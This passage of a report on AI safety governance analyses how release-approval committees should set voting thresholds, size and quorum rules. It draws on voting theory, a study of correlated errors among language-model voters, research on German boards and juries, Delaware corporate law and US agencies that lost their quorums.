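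More accurate members help more than additional ones. If the five members were each right 90% of the time, a 4–1 vote would make the odds 729 to 1, enough even when a wrongful release is 100 times worse. Strong evidence from before the vote helps too. If earlier tests already make a model ten times as likely to be safe as unsafe, the committee can divide *L* by ten, and a 4–1 vote is again enough at *L* = 100. But the committee can't make this adjustment if the members base their votes on those tests, because that would count the same evidence twice.

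The rule also assumes that members are equally good at recognising safe and unsafe models. Suppose cautious members vote yes on 50% of safe models and only 5% of unsafe ones. A yes from one of them multiplies the odds of safety by ten, and a no roughly halves them. Two yes votes out of five are then enough at *L* = 10, and three are enough at *L* = 100. If members instead lean towards release, approving 95% of safe models but also 50% of unsafe ones, only a unanimous yes is enough at *L* = 10. A strict threshold therefore makes most sense when members are inclined to approve, since it's partly redundant with cautious members.

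### Thresholds for committees of AI agents

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) combines error costs with shared mistakes in one model. Each AI agent approves or rejects a proposal that is either good or bad, and the committee accepts it if at least *k* agents approve. Each agent's judgment depends partly on a factor that all agents share and partly on one specific to that agent. The shared factor can have more influence when the proposal is bad, as it would if agents made independent mistakes about good proposals but all fell for the same trick in a bad one.

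Their main theorem comes from looking at one borderline case at a time. Raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 changes the decision only for proposals with exactly *k* approvals. The change is worthwhile if the bad proposals with that count outweigh the good ones, after weighting the bad ones by how much worse it is to accept a bad proposal than to reject a good one. The best threshold is therefore the first *k* at which the bad proposals don't outweigh the good ones. In the five-member example, raising the threshold from three votes to four blocks another 30.9 of every 100 safe models and another 13.2 of every 100 unsafe ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful release is more than 2.33 times as bad as a wrongful block. Going from four votes to five is worthwhile only if it is more than 12.7 times as bad, which agrees with the logarithm rule.

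This stopping rule relies on more approvals always being stronger evidence that a proposal is good. Li and Hai prove that this condition holds for identical agents whose errors are equally correlated on good and bad proposals. When the correlations differ, the condition can fail, and a designer then has to calculate the loss for every threshold and compare them. Whatever the pattern of votes, the best threshold never falls when the loss from a wrongful release increases.

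Shared errors also limit how much extra members can help. Even with an unlimited number of agents, a majority vote errs with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where *p* is each agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation in their underlying judgments, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents at 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, this minimum error rate is about 25%, compared with 30% for one agent. A higher threshold also protects less when errors are shared. In the simpler shared-signal model with *c* = 0.5, moving from three votes to five cuts wrongful releases only from 23.2% to 15.1%, while wrongful blocks rise from 23.2% to 56.6%.

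Li and Hai tested the model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They set aside half the cases in each task for testing. Asking one language model the same question repeatedly barely helped, because its answers were almost perfectly correlated. Pairs of openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. After adjustment for ability and task, models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families, so choosing models from different makers doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

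The main practical gain came from taking costs into account. On a scale where simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, choosing the threshold from the costs while assuming that members' errors were independent lowered the loss to 52.50, and including the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came without knowing how the errors were related. Larger committees helped modestly on three tasks. On fact-checking, going from 3 members to 25 lowered the loss from 0.245 to 0.194, but on mathematics the loss rose slightly.

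The arithmetic of thresholds carries over to people, because it depends only on how often members approve safe and unsafe models together. The correlations don't carry over, because these models answered separately, without discussion or any stake in the outcome, and on questions with known answers. A human committee may also decide only a handful of releases a year, too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, and for many releases no one will ever learn whether a block was justified. A company can still set a plausible range for *L*, say 10 to 50, and check whether the same threshold is best across it. For five independent members who are each right 70% of the time, requiring four votes is best up to about 12.7 and requiring all five is best from there to about 69, so the choice depends on whether *L* is above or below 12.7.

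### When a unanimous yes is weaker evidence

If members sometimes all follow the same signal, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a near-unanimous one. In the shared-signal model with *c* = 0.5, a 4–1 vote can happen only when members judge independently, so the odds of safety after one are 12.7 to 1. A 5–0 vote may reflect only the shared signal, so the odds after one are only 2.9 to 1.

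Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* applies this reasoning to capture. The Sanhedrin, the high court of Talmudic law, acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that this rule makes sense if an outside power sometimes controls the whole court. A controlled court always returns the unanimous verdict that power wants, so a single dissent is evidence that the judges were free. If five members are each right 70% of the time, Dewan's formula implies that a 1.2% chance of full control is enough to make a 5–0 approval weaker evidence than a 4–1 approval.

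A company shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule. On a committee of five, someone who controlled every vote could probably arrange a token dissent. In Li and Hai's model, unanimous approval is still the strongest evidence for a proposal when agents' errors are equally correlated on good and bad proposals, but it becomes weaker evidence when agents err together more on bad ones.

Disagreement is normal even in a good committee. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula for how often a panel appears split, five independent members who are each right 70% of the time would divide 3–2 in 44% of decisions and be unanimous in only 17%. A committee that always agrees is either judging easy cases or not judging independently.

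### Members who vote against their own judgment

These calculations assume that members vote for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) show in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimity rule can give them a reason not to. Suppose all five members must approve a release, and one privately doubts that the model is safe. That member's vote matters only if the other four vote yes. But if those four have judged the model safe, their combined evidence may outweigh one person's doubt, so the doubter votes yes too. If others reason the same way, a unanimous yes no longer shows that all five members privately judged the model safe.

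The effect depends on how much worse members think it is to release an unsafe model than to block a safe one. If they think the two errors are equally bad, about 58% of members with private doubts vote yes in equilibrium, where nobody can do better by voting differently. The committee then releases 17.8% of unsafe models and blocks 48.8% of safe ones. If members voted honestly under simple majority rule, both error rates would be lower, at 16.3%. If members think a wrongful release is 10 times worse, only about 3% of those with doubts vote yes, and the committee releases 0.35% of unsafe models.

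A company that writes unanimity into its charter because it fears wrongful releases can therefore lose much of the protection it wanted by appointing members who fear them less. A threshold that suits the members' own view of the costs avoids this problem. With *L* = 10 and four votes needed, a doubter's vote matters when the other four have split 3–1. Voting yes would release the model on evidence worth only 2.3 to 1, so the doubter has good reason to vote no.

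Discussion may remove most of the problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model. It finds general conditions under which jurors do best by voting sincerely and unanimity produces fewer trial errors than any other rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model reaches the opposite conclusion mainly because its jurors can't tell one another what they know.

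Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in laboratory experiments. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different results, in the directions the theory of strategic voting predicts. When participants could talk first, the differences shrank considerably and the groups made better decisions under every rule. Strategic voting is therefore probably a bigger danger for a committee that votes by email, or whose members see the evidence separately, than for one that meets and argues. But talking may help a real committee less, because its members, unlike laboratory participants, may owe their seats to a company with a launch date to meet.

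## Choose a size: evidence from boards, juries and rate-setting committees

The formulas for majority voting assume that a member's accuracy does not depend on the size of the committee. In practice, members may read the papers less carefully when eleven others have them too, or voice a doubt more readily when a colleague shares it. Only studies of groups at work can measure these effects. The strongest evidence comes from German company boards, followed by laboratory experiments and research on juries.

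### German boards with 12 or 16 seats

A large German company has two boards. The management board runs the company, and the supervisory board appoints, advises and oversees the managers. Since 1976 the law has required at least 12 supervisory seats for companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees, 16 for those with up to 20,000, and 20 above that. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) uses the step at 10,000 employees as a natural experiment. A company with 9,900 employees should resemble one with 10,100 in most respects, but the legal minimum for the second is four seats higher. If performance drops abruptly at that point, the larger board is the likely cause.

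Jenter and colleagues' main sample covers 67 companies with 7,500 to 12,500 domestic employees between 1987 and 2016. Return on assets, a year's operating profit as a percentage of total assets, fell by 2 to 3 percentage points at the threshold, against a sample average of 7%. Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, fell by about 0.20, against an average of 1.35. They found no significant drop when they ran the same test at eight other employee counts, where the law changes nothing.

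Many companies below the threshold had chosen larger boards than they needed, so the average board grew only from 13.8 to 16.0 members. Correcting for this gives an estimated loss of 5 to 6 points from having a large board, but the threshold predicts board size too weakly in this sample for that estimate to be reliable.

A company could also have stayed below 10,000 employees on purpose, for example by hiring abroad. Jenter and colleagues found no sign of this, but they ran a second test in which that would have been harder to do. They compared 38 companies that had more than 10,000 employees just before the law passed with 38 smaller ones. Over the next few years the median board grew from 13 to 20 members in the first group and from 9 to 12 in the second. Return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points more in the first group.

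The two tests have different weaknesses but agree on the direction, which is good evidence that very large boards do some harm. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because it implies that a few extra supervisors cost a company about a third of its operating profit, and small samples often exaggerate effects. Comparing the same company before and after it crossed the threshold gave a drop of only 1.2 to 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Jenter and colleagues conclude that the harm is a lasting feature of large boards and doesn't come from the disruption of adding directors. Part of the main estimate may instead reflect other differences between the companies.

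The finding on acquisitions is the most relevant to a safety committee. Large acquisitions typically need the supervisory board's consent, much as a release needs a committee's consent under an approval rule. Across 147 deals, share prices did 1.5 to 3.2 points worse around the announcement for buyers just above the threshold. The number of deals didn't change significantly, so the larger boards apparently consented about as often, but to worse deals.

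Return on assets is a poor measure for a safety committee, which exists partly to make a company give up profit. A board that blocked dangerous projects more often might score worse on it. This objection applies less to the acquisitions result, though investors' reactions also measure commercial value.

The extra seats also changed the board's makeup. Shareholders and employees each hold half the seats, so going from 12 to 16 adds two shareholder representatives and two employees, while the trade unions keep their two. The new directors tended to be busier and less experienced than the existing ones, though these differences weren't statistically significant. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a larger board from the effect of less suitable recruits. An AI company that struggles to find independent experts could have either problem if it enlarged its committee.

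### Why older studies of boards prove less

Most earlier research found that companies with smaller boards performed better. Jenter and colleagues trace this literature back to at least Yermack (1996) and list similar results from the United Kingdom, Finland, Switzerland and elsewhere. They also list studies that found no significant relationship between board size and performance in the Netherlands and South Korea, and a positive one in Australia and among American banks.

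These correlations are hard to interpret because companies choose their own board sizes, and a company in trouble may add directors, in which case poor performance causes the large board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), among others, treat board size as a response to a company's circumstances. On that view, a complex company may gain from a larger board because its managers need more kinds of advice, while the same board would only slow down a simple company. An AI developer whose models raise questions about biology, cybersecurity and law is closer to the complex case. The German study can't rule out a gain for complex companies, because it measured an average across companies that the law forced to expand their boards.

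The average board of an American public company shrank from 11 members to 9 after the 1950s, even though the companies grew much larger, according to research that Jenter and colleagues cite. This is weak evidence that 9 is better than 11, because chief executives also influence board size and may prefer boards that are easier to manage.

### Four students or eight

Rate-setting committees resemble a safety committee more closely than company boards do, because they make one technical decision at a time from uncertain data. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, reproduced the task with 252 students at Berkeley. In each game, players set the interest rate for a simulated economy over 20 quarters. At a random moment a permanent shock hit the economy, and players had to notice it among smaller random disturbances and then counteract it. They scored up to 100 points for keeping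 unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%, and lost points each time they changed the rate. Each student played 12 games alone, 12 in a group of four or eight, and 12 alone again.

In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, groups averaged 86.6 and individuals 81.1. An earlier run at Princeton with groups of five had produced a smaller gap, 88.3 to 85.3. Groups of eight beat groups of four by 2.3 points, partly because they happened to have better players. The gap shrank to 1.3 points after they adjusted for how well the members had played alone. When they also adjusted for the best player in each group, the gap was about 1 point and not statistically significant.

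Members' ability mattered much more than their number. Group size alone explained 3% of the variation in group scores, and adding members' average ability raised this to 24%. Above a solo score of about 80, however, greater ability no longer improved the group's result.

The larger groups were no faster to react to the shock and no more likely to move the rate in the right direction. The only difference Blinder and Morgan found was that the larger groups changed the rate slightly less often, by 0.27 changes per game out of about 2.25. Each change lowered the final score by only half a point, so the penalties they avoided account for about 0.13 of the 1.3-point advantage. Avoiding mistaken changes may explain some of the rest.

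Blinder and Morgan suggest three reasons why groups of four and eight differed so little. The best size might be about six, which would put four and eight almost equally far from it. The two sizes might also be too close together to differ much. Or the gain from adding people might be small because every player did the same job. In a committee of specialists, each new person adds more, so the benefits of size should fade more slowly. An AI safety committee could include specialists, such as one person who understands biological weapons and another who understands how companies hide bad news.

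The experiment left out most of what makes large committees difficult. Participants played 36 games in a session of about 90 minutes, with no papers to read beforehand, so no one could leave the preparation to others. Every member of a group wanted a high score. They also saw new figures after every decision, unlike a committee that has blocked a model. Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how many quarters of data a group needed, not by minutes, so their finding that groups decide as quickly as individuals is weak evidence of how long a committee needs to meet before a launch.

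In *Committees Versus Individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) repeated the Princeton experiment with students in London and also found that groups did better than individuals. They read earlier research as suggesting that a group should do at least as well as its average member, as long as it doesn't agree too easily or too quickly.

### Six jurors or twelve

Research on juries points towards larger groups. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies comparing juries of 6 and 12, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately.

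Much of the research followed a 1970 ruling in which the US Supreme Court allowed juries of six in criminal trials. All nine justices agreed in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978) that five was too few, which made six the minimum. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion reviewed the evidence, including mock trials in which student juries of 12 reached the correct verdict 83% of the time and juries of 6 did so 69% of the time. With people who had served as jurors, the figures were 71% and 57%.

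A gap of 14 points is much larger than any in the rate-setting experiment, but the researcher, Michael Saks, counted a verdict as correct if it was the one that juries of that type consistently reached. The figures therefore show that larger juries are more predictable, which is valuable, but a predictable jury can still be consistently wrong.

Other evidence suggests that small juries vary more. In one set of civil cases that the Supreme Court discussed, the standard deviation of damages was $58,335 for juries of 6 and $24,834 for juries of 12, although the averages were similar. For a safety committee, the equivalent would be two similar models getting different decisions because of who happened to sit on the committee. A standing committee has less of this problem because the same people judge every model, but their shared quirks then affect every decision.

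Blackmun also cited a calculation of the best jury size. Two researchers, Nagel and Neef, assumed that convicting an innocent person is 10 times worse than acquitting a guilty one, and found that six to eight jurors minimized the total harm from errors. That result doesn't carry over to a committee that decides by majority, even one that considers a wrongful release 10 times worse than a wrongful block. Criminal juries normally have to be unanimous, so each added juror is another person who can prevent a conviction. A larger jury therefore convicts fewer innocent people but also fewer guilty ones, and raising the voting threshold has the same effect.

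*Ballew* is weak support for any minimum size. According to *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, no research available at the time distinguished juries of five from juries of six. The studies in Blackmun's opinion mostly compared six with twelve, but he used them to reject five while reaffirming that six was enough. Only one other justice joined his opinion in full. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by two others, wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere", though he admitted that the difference between five and six was hard to justify.

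In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to reconsider whether six jurors are enough in criminal cases by hearing the appeal of a Florida chiropractor convicted by a six-person jury, as Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*. The chiropractor's lawyers argue mainly from what "jury" meant in 1791, so a ruling in his favour might rest on history rather than on how well small juries perform.

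In Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues' *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), twelve jury scholars argue to the Court that juries of 12 discuss more issues, disagree more vigorously and recall the evidence better than smaller ones. They concede that speaking time is more evenly spread in small juries. The brief supports one side of a lawsuit, and its signatories include Saks and other researchers whose work it cites, so it isn't an independent check on that research.

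Their most useful point for a small committee is that one dissenter against five is in a weaker position than two against ten. In 1970 the Court had assumed the two situations were the same, but the studies it cited had found otherwise. In Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, two people together resisted a majority far better than one person alone, while the size of the majority hardly mattered. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who studied real juries, similarly found that jurors rarely held out to the end unless others had sided with them at the start.

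### The sizes that central banks chose

Blinder and Morgan report a 2007 survey of central banks' rate-setting committees, in which the mean and median size were both about seven. Most committees had between five and ten members, sizes ranged from 3 to 21, and odd sizes were far more common than even ones.

Central banks have good reason to design their committees carefully, because their errors are expensive and public, but they may also have copied one another or added seats to represent regions and member states, as the European Central Bank does. Blinder and Morgan say that the variety of sizes in use offers little guidance about which works best. The survey mainly shows that a technical body can run for years with about seven members.

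### What changes as a committee grows

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different sizes and tasks. The harm to German companies appeared when boards grew from about 14 members to 16 or more, while the jury research found gains from 6 to 12 members and the Berkeley experiment found a small gain from 4 to 8. Jurors sit through the whole trial, and the students had nothing to prepare, but a supervisory director has other work and can arrive without having read the papers. Members of an AI safety committee weigh evidence like jurors but usually serve part-time like directors.

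The table shows how four pressures change with size. Speaking time is each member's equal share of a 90-minute discussion. The number of pairs is a rough measure of coordination, since any two members may need to settle a disagreement. The fourth column gives the increase in the accuracy of a majority vote if one more member reads the evidence when everyone else already has. It assumes that members are right 70% of the time if they have read the evidence and half the time if they haven't. The last column is the chance that a member with a doubt has at least one ally, if each colleague independently has a one-in-five chance of sharing it.

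| Members | Speaking time each | Pairs of members | Gain from one member's reading | Chance that a doubter has an ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes | 3 | 8.4 points | 36% |
| 5 | 18 minutes | 10 | 5.3 points | 59% |
| 7 | 13 minutes | 21 | 3.7 points | 74% |
| 9 | 10 minutes | 36 | 2.7 points | 83% |
| 13 | 7 minutes | 78 | 1.6 points | 93% |

The fourth column shows why members *free-ride*, or leave the work to others. Reading a long test report takes a member the same hours on any committee, but it improves the decision only about half as much on a committee of nine as on a committee of five. If several members skip the report for this reason, the larger committee can end up with fewer people who know the evidence. Dividing the report among specialists reduces the workload, but the others then have to trust each specialist's account.

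Larger committees do better in the last column, and most of the improvement comes from the first few added members. Going from three members to seven doubles the chance that a doubter has an ally, while going from nine to thirteen adds only 10 points. The figures would be lower if the company chose members who all thought alike.

Larger groups also bring a wider range of knowledge, but this matters less for a committee than for a jury. Courts draw jurors largely at random. If 10% of the population holds some viewpoint, about 47% of juries of 6 and 72% of juries of 12 will include someone who holds it, according to a calculation in Calabresi and colleagues' brief. A company can choose its members, so it can appoint a virologist to a committee of five, and extra seats help most with perspectives that nobody thought to look for.

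Small groups can be more accurate than large ones when some cases are deceptive. Suppose that 70% of decisions are straightforward and each member gets them right 90% of the time. In the other 30%, the tests are misleading and each member is right only 35% of the time. If members judge independently within each type of case, one person is right in 73.5% of all cases. A majority of three or five is right in 76.5%, a majority of nine in 75.1%, and a majority of an infinitely large committee in only 70%. Five members get 99% of the straightforward cases right, so additional members mostly add errors in the deceptive ones. These percentages are invented, and the best size depends on them.

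### A range of five to nine seats

Five to nine seats is a reasonable range for a committee that decides whether a model goes ahead. The evidence is too coarse to choose between five and seven.

The lower limit depends more on reasoning than on measurement. In the Berkeley study, groups of four did almost as well as groups of eight, so a company with a good committee of four shouldn't expect much better judgment from a fifth member. The argument for at least five is that smaller committees are more exposed to ties and absences, and a lone doubter is less likely to have an ally. None of these studies tested a group of two or three, so they offer no support for a committee as small as Anthropic's two-member safety and risk committee. OpenAI's four-member committee is just below the range, and Anthropic's trust and board are within it.

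The upper limit is less firm. No study here found that nine members do worse than seven, and the jury research suggests that twelve can do better than six. The German results are evidence only against boards of roughly 14 or more. The reasons to stop at about nine are practical. In a larger committee, each member has less time to speak and less reason to prepare, and independent experts are scarce. A company that recruits specialists and gives them staff could justify ten or eleven members. A committee whose members get the test results only a few days before a launch should probably stay near five.

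None of this research measured how well a group handles a rare catastrophe. The German study measured profits and share prices, the experiment used a short game with immediate feedback, and the jury studies concerned cases that courts see every day. A committee might decide a hundred ordinary releases well and still miss a dangerous one, and no available data could show whether five members or nine would be more likely to catch it. The range is therefore a sensible default that new evidence could easily change.

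## Set the quorum and plan for vacancies and recusals

A committee with five to nine seats will often meet without all its members, and the quorum determines whether those present can still act. A quorum that is too low lets two or three people decide for the whole committee, while one that is too high often prevents any decision, so the default in the committee's approval rule or stop rule applies.

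### What to count the quorum against

A charter can set the quorum as a share of the seats or as a share of the members in office. A voting threshold can also be a share of the members present, but a quorum cannot. The table covers a five-seat committee as its members leave one by one. It assumes that each remaining member is available and free of conflicts for 85% of meetings, independently of the others.

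| Members in office | Quorum: majority of seats | Chance of reaching it | Quorum: majority of members in office | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 97.3% | 3 | 97.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 89.0% | 3 | 89.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 61.4% | 2 | 93.9% |
| 2 | 3 | Impossible | 2 | 72.3% |
| 1 | 3 | Impossible | 1 | 85.0% |

If the quorum counts seats, the committee can no longer act once only two members remain. If it counts members in office, the committee can always act, but vacancies can eventually leave one member deciding alone. Under this second rule, going from four members to three even makes meetings easier to hold, because the quorum drops from three to two.

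Members may also leave together. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an outside ethics board with eleven members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that nine of them resigned in 2022, after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Under a seat-based quorum, a majority would have been six, so the two who stayed could have decided nothing. Under an office-based quorum, they could have approved the drones, and the resignations would have left control with the members who objected least.

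Whether to base the quorum on total seats or members in office therefore depends on the motion. Total seats are safer for a vote to release a model, because vacancies then make approval harder and the company has a reason to fill them. Members in office are safer for a vote to halt a model, because vacancies then don't make a halt harder to approve. One committee can use both rules. The charter should make reducing the number of seats at least as hard as approving a release, because fewer seats can also mean a lower seat-based quorum.

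### What Delaware law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so state law fills the gaps in their own rules. Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board's quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, while a committee's is a majority of the directors "then serving" on it. In both cases the company's rules can lower the quorum to one third, and a majority of those present decides unless the rules require more votes. The table shows the fewest votes that can pass a motion when only a quorum attends.

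| Body | Default quorum | Votes that decide | Lowest quorum the bylaws can set | Votes that decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board with 7 seats | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Committee with 5 serving | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Committee with 4 serving | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Committee with 2 serving | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

By default, two directors can decide for a four-member committee like OpenAI's. If one member of a two-member committee like Anthropic's resigned, the other could act alone with all the powers the board had delegated. The one-third minimum may not protect OpenAI's foundation, because Delaware lets corporations without shares, a form many non-profits take, set a lower quorum for their governing body. Outside panels and staff review boards aren't committees of directors, so these defaults don't apply to them and their charters have to state a quorum.

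The Delaware case *Applied Energetics v. Farley* shows how much the base used to calculate a quorum matters. George Farley was the only director left on a board with three seats when he issued himself 25 million shares and set his salary at $150,000 a year. The court held that he could not validly do either, because a quorum was a majority of the three seats, or two directors. If he had been the last member of a three-person committee, the default rule would have given him a quorum.

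California law lets a majority of the directors present make most board decisions, but requires a majority of all seats for some. If four directors of a seven-seat board attend, three of them can pass an ordinary motion, but they can't set up a committee, as California Corporate & Securities Law's *The Case of the Insufficient Majority* points out. An AI company could likewise let a majority of those present handle routine business and require a majority of all seats to approve a release.

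### Two members, nearly 600 decisions

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US labor law, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. The law also lets it delegate its powers to a group of three members, which has a quorum of two. At the end of 2007 the board had four members, two of whom had terms about to expire. The four delegated the board's powers to a group of three, and within days only two members remained.

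Those two continued as a quorum of the group for 27 months and decided nearly 600 cases, all ones on which they agreed. New Process Steel, a company that had lost before them, argued that they had no authority, and in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion held that the group had to keep three members to hold the board's powers. Two members could act when the third was absent, but not when the third seat was vacant. Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent objected that this reading left the board unable to act, which Congress could hardly have wanted.

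About a hundred of the decisions were still under appeal when the Court ruled, and the board sent those cases to new panels of at least three members. Parties to most of the other cases had already complied or settled, which limited the practical damage. But the board had spent more than two years relying on a clause that didn't cover its situation. An AI company could have a worse problem if its committee approved a release without a valid quorum, because a new panel couldn't recall published weights. A charter should specify separately what happens when a member is absent, when a member is recused and when a seat is empty.

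### Three agencies without a quorum since 2025

The labor board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox. Within months, the FEC also lost its quorum, as did the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals of dismissals and other discipline.

| Agency | Seats | Quorum | Period without a quorum | Backlog | Latest known position |
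|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEC | 6 | 4 | From spring 2025 | More than 300 enforcement cases | 2 members; Senate vote on 2 nominees due 7 December 2026 |
| NLRB | 5 | 3 | January 2025 to January 2026 | 500 cases | 4 members after August 2026 |
| MSPB | 3 | 2 | April to October 2025 | About 1,300 petitions | 2 members in April 2026 |

The FEC's current period without a quorum is the longest in its history. According to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, it has lasted 19 months, and roughly a third of the waiting cases are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Even if the Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have exactly four members, two from each party, and its four-vote rule will require all of them to attend and agree on any important action. If each member were independently available 85% of the time,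 all four would be available only 52% of the time. The next vacancy would also be hard to fill, because Democrats will control the Senate from January and can block Trump's nominees.

The labor board went 345 days without a quorum, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. It kept running partly because it had delegated some of its work to staff, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Mountain of Work Newly Constituted Labor Board Faces Immense Backlog of Cases* (2026) explains. But it issued only 86 decisions in contested cases in 2025, 67% fewer than the year before, according to the law firm McNees. The delay also favoured parties that had lost before a judge. Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the board, told the news outlet NOTUS that such a party could "get a case stuck" just by appealing.

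An earlier gap at the MSPB, from January 2017 to March 2022, lasted longer and left about 3,700 petitions waiting. During the 2025 gap, staff kept drafting decisions and the one remaining member could keep voting on them (MSPB, *FAQs Absence of Board Quorum*, 2025), but the board could not issue any. It would be sensible for an AI committee to keep preparing cases during a gap too, because the remaining members could then give a new colleague a prepared case instead of a pile of unread reports.

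These bodies show how quorums fail, but they are a poor guide to how often that would happen at a company. Filling a seat on a federal agency takes a president and a Senate majority, whereas a company's board can usually appoint a committee member in a day. In both settings, though, somebody gains when there is no quorum. At the FEC, the accused gain as the time limit approaches, and at the labor board, whoever lost the first ruling gains. Under a stop rule, an AI company's management would gain.

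### Quorums that name roles

A committee can meet a quorum based only on headcount without the right people in the room, so US rules on research with human subjects also require someone in a particular role to attend. Every research ethics board needs at least five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. The board can review a study at a meeting only if a majority of its members attend, including at least one non-scientist. If the only non-scientist present leaves early, the board has to stop voting.

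Nuclear plants have similar committees, which review tests, changes to the plant and safety violations. A plant's technical specifications are conditions of its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's older standard wording for them required a quorum of the chair or a designated substitute plus a set number of other members, commonly four. No more than two alternates could vote at a meeting. A second committee reviewed the plant from outside its daily management, and only a minority of its quorum could be directly responsible for running the plant. Many plants have since moved these rules into their quality-assurance programmes.

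A quorum of five doesn't add much independence to an internal model review board if most of the board's members report to the executive who wants the launch. The board could require that people outside the product team make up a majority of any meeting that votes on a release.

Each role required for quorum makes it more likely that a committee can't meet. Suppose a five-member committee has a quorum of three that must include its only biosecurity expert. If each member is available 85% of the time, the committee can meet 84.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% without that requirement. With two qualified members among the five, it could meet 96.0% of the time. A committee should therefore have at least two people who can fill each role its charter requires.

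### How often enough members will be free

The binomial formula used earlier for the accuracy of a majority vote also gives the chance of reaching a quorum if availability replaces accuracy. The table again assumes each person has an 85% chance of being available. The two alternates can replace absent or conflicted members.

| Quorum | 5 members | 4 members, 1 seat vacant | 5 members and 2 alternates | 4 members and 2 alternates |
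|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.3% | 89.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 52.2% | 98.8% | 95.3% |

Without alternates, a committee with a quorum of three falls short of it at about one meeting in 37, and a committee with a quorum of four at one in six. With one seat vacant, those rates rise to one in nine and about one in two. Alternates make even a quorum of four workable when a seat is vacant. If only one alternate may vote at a time, a full committee with a quorum of four can still meet 97.0% of the time.

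Real absences cluster, for example around holidays or when a company brings a launch forward. Suppose that at one meeting in ten, each person's chance of attending falls to 50%. A committee of five with a quorum of three then lacks a quorum at 7.4% of meetings, compared with 2.7% without clustering. Adding two alternates reduces the 7.4% to 2.4%.

Alternates give a committee of five the same attendance as two more seats would, without dividing the discussion among more people. Alternates must read the same papers as members, or they will vote on evidence they don't know. The charter should also fix the order in which they step in, so that nobody can choose a substitute for how that person is likely to vote.

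Delaware's rules create two problems that a sentence in the committee's charter can settle. If a company's bylaws allow it, the members who attend a committee meeting can unanimously appoint another director to replace an absent one, even when they aren't a quorum. One member attending alone could therefore choose the replacement, perhaps the chief executive. The National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members "Then Serving"?* raises the second problem, which is whether alternates count towards the total used to set the quorum. If a committee has four members and two alternates, the quorum is three if alternates don't count and four if they do.

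### Recusals

The MSPB regained its quorum in October 2025 but still can't decide many of its cases. With two members in office and a quorum of two, one recusal prevents it from deciding a case, and the administrative judge's ruling stands. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this had happened in about 40% of appeals from administrative judges' rulings. The two members had recused themselves more than 140 times by April 2026. A spokesman said the board had dealt with many of these cases early to clear its backlog, so the rate should fall.

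Henry Kerner, the acting chair, accounted for more than 100 of the recusals, mostly because he used to run the agency that investigates whistleblowers' complaints. His conflicts came from his career, so they were predictable and recurring. An AI safety committee has the same difficulty, because many people who understand advanced models have worked for, invested in or advised the companies that build them. A member with shares in the company has a conflict of interest at every release, so the 85% assumption doesn't apply to that member. If a member would have to withdraw from most votes, the company should appoint somebody else.

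A charter also has to specify whether a recused member counts as present, and many don't. Research ethics boards don't count members with a conflict, while Delaware has long let interested directors count towards a board's quorum. Suppose a committee has five members and a quorum of four. All five attend, two recuse themselves, and two of the other three favour release. If the recused members don't count, there is no quorum and the default applies. If they count towards both the quorum and the majority of those present, the motion needs three votes and fails. If they count towards the quorum only, two votes are enough to approve the release.

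Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law protects deals between a company and its own directors from legal challenge. One way to qualify is to get approval from a majority of the disinterested directors then serving, even if they are fewer than a quorum. If most of the board has a conflict, the decision goes to a committee of at least two disinterested directors. Releasing an AI model isn't normally a deal of this kind, so the section wouldn't apply on its own, but a charter can copy its approach by requiring a majority of all members without a conflict.

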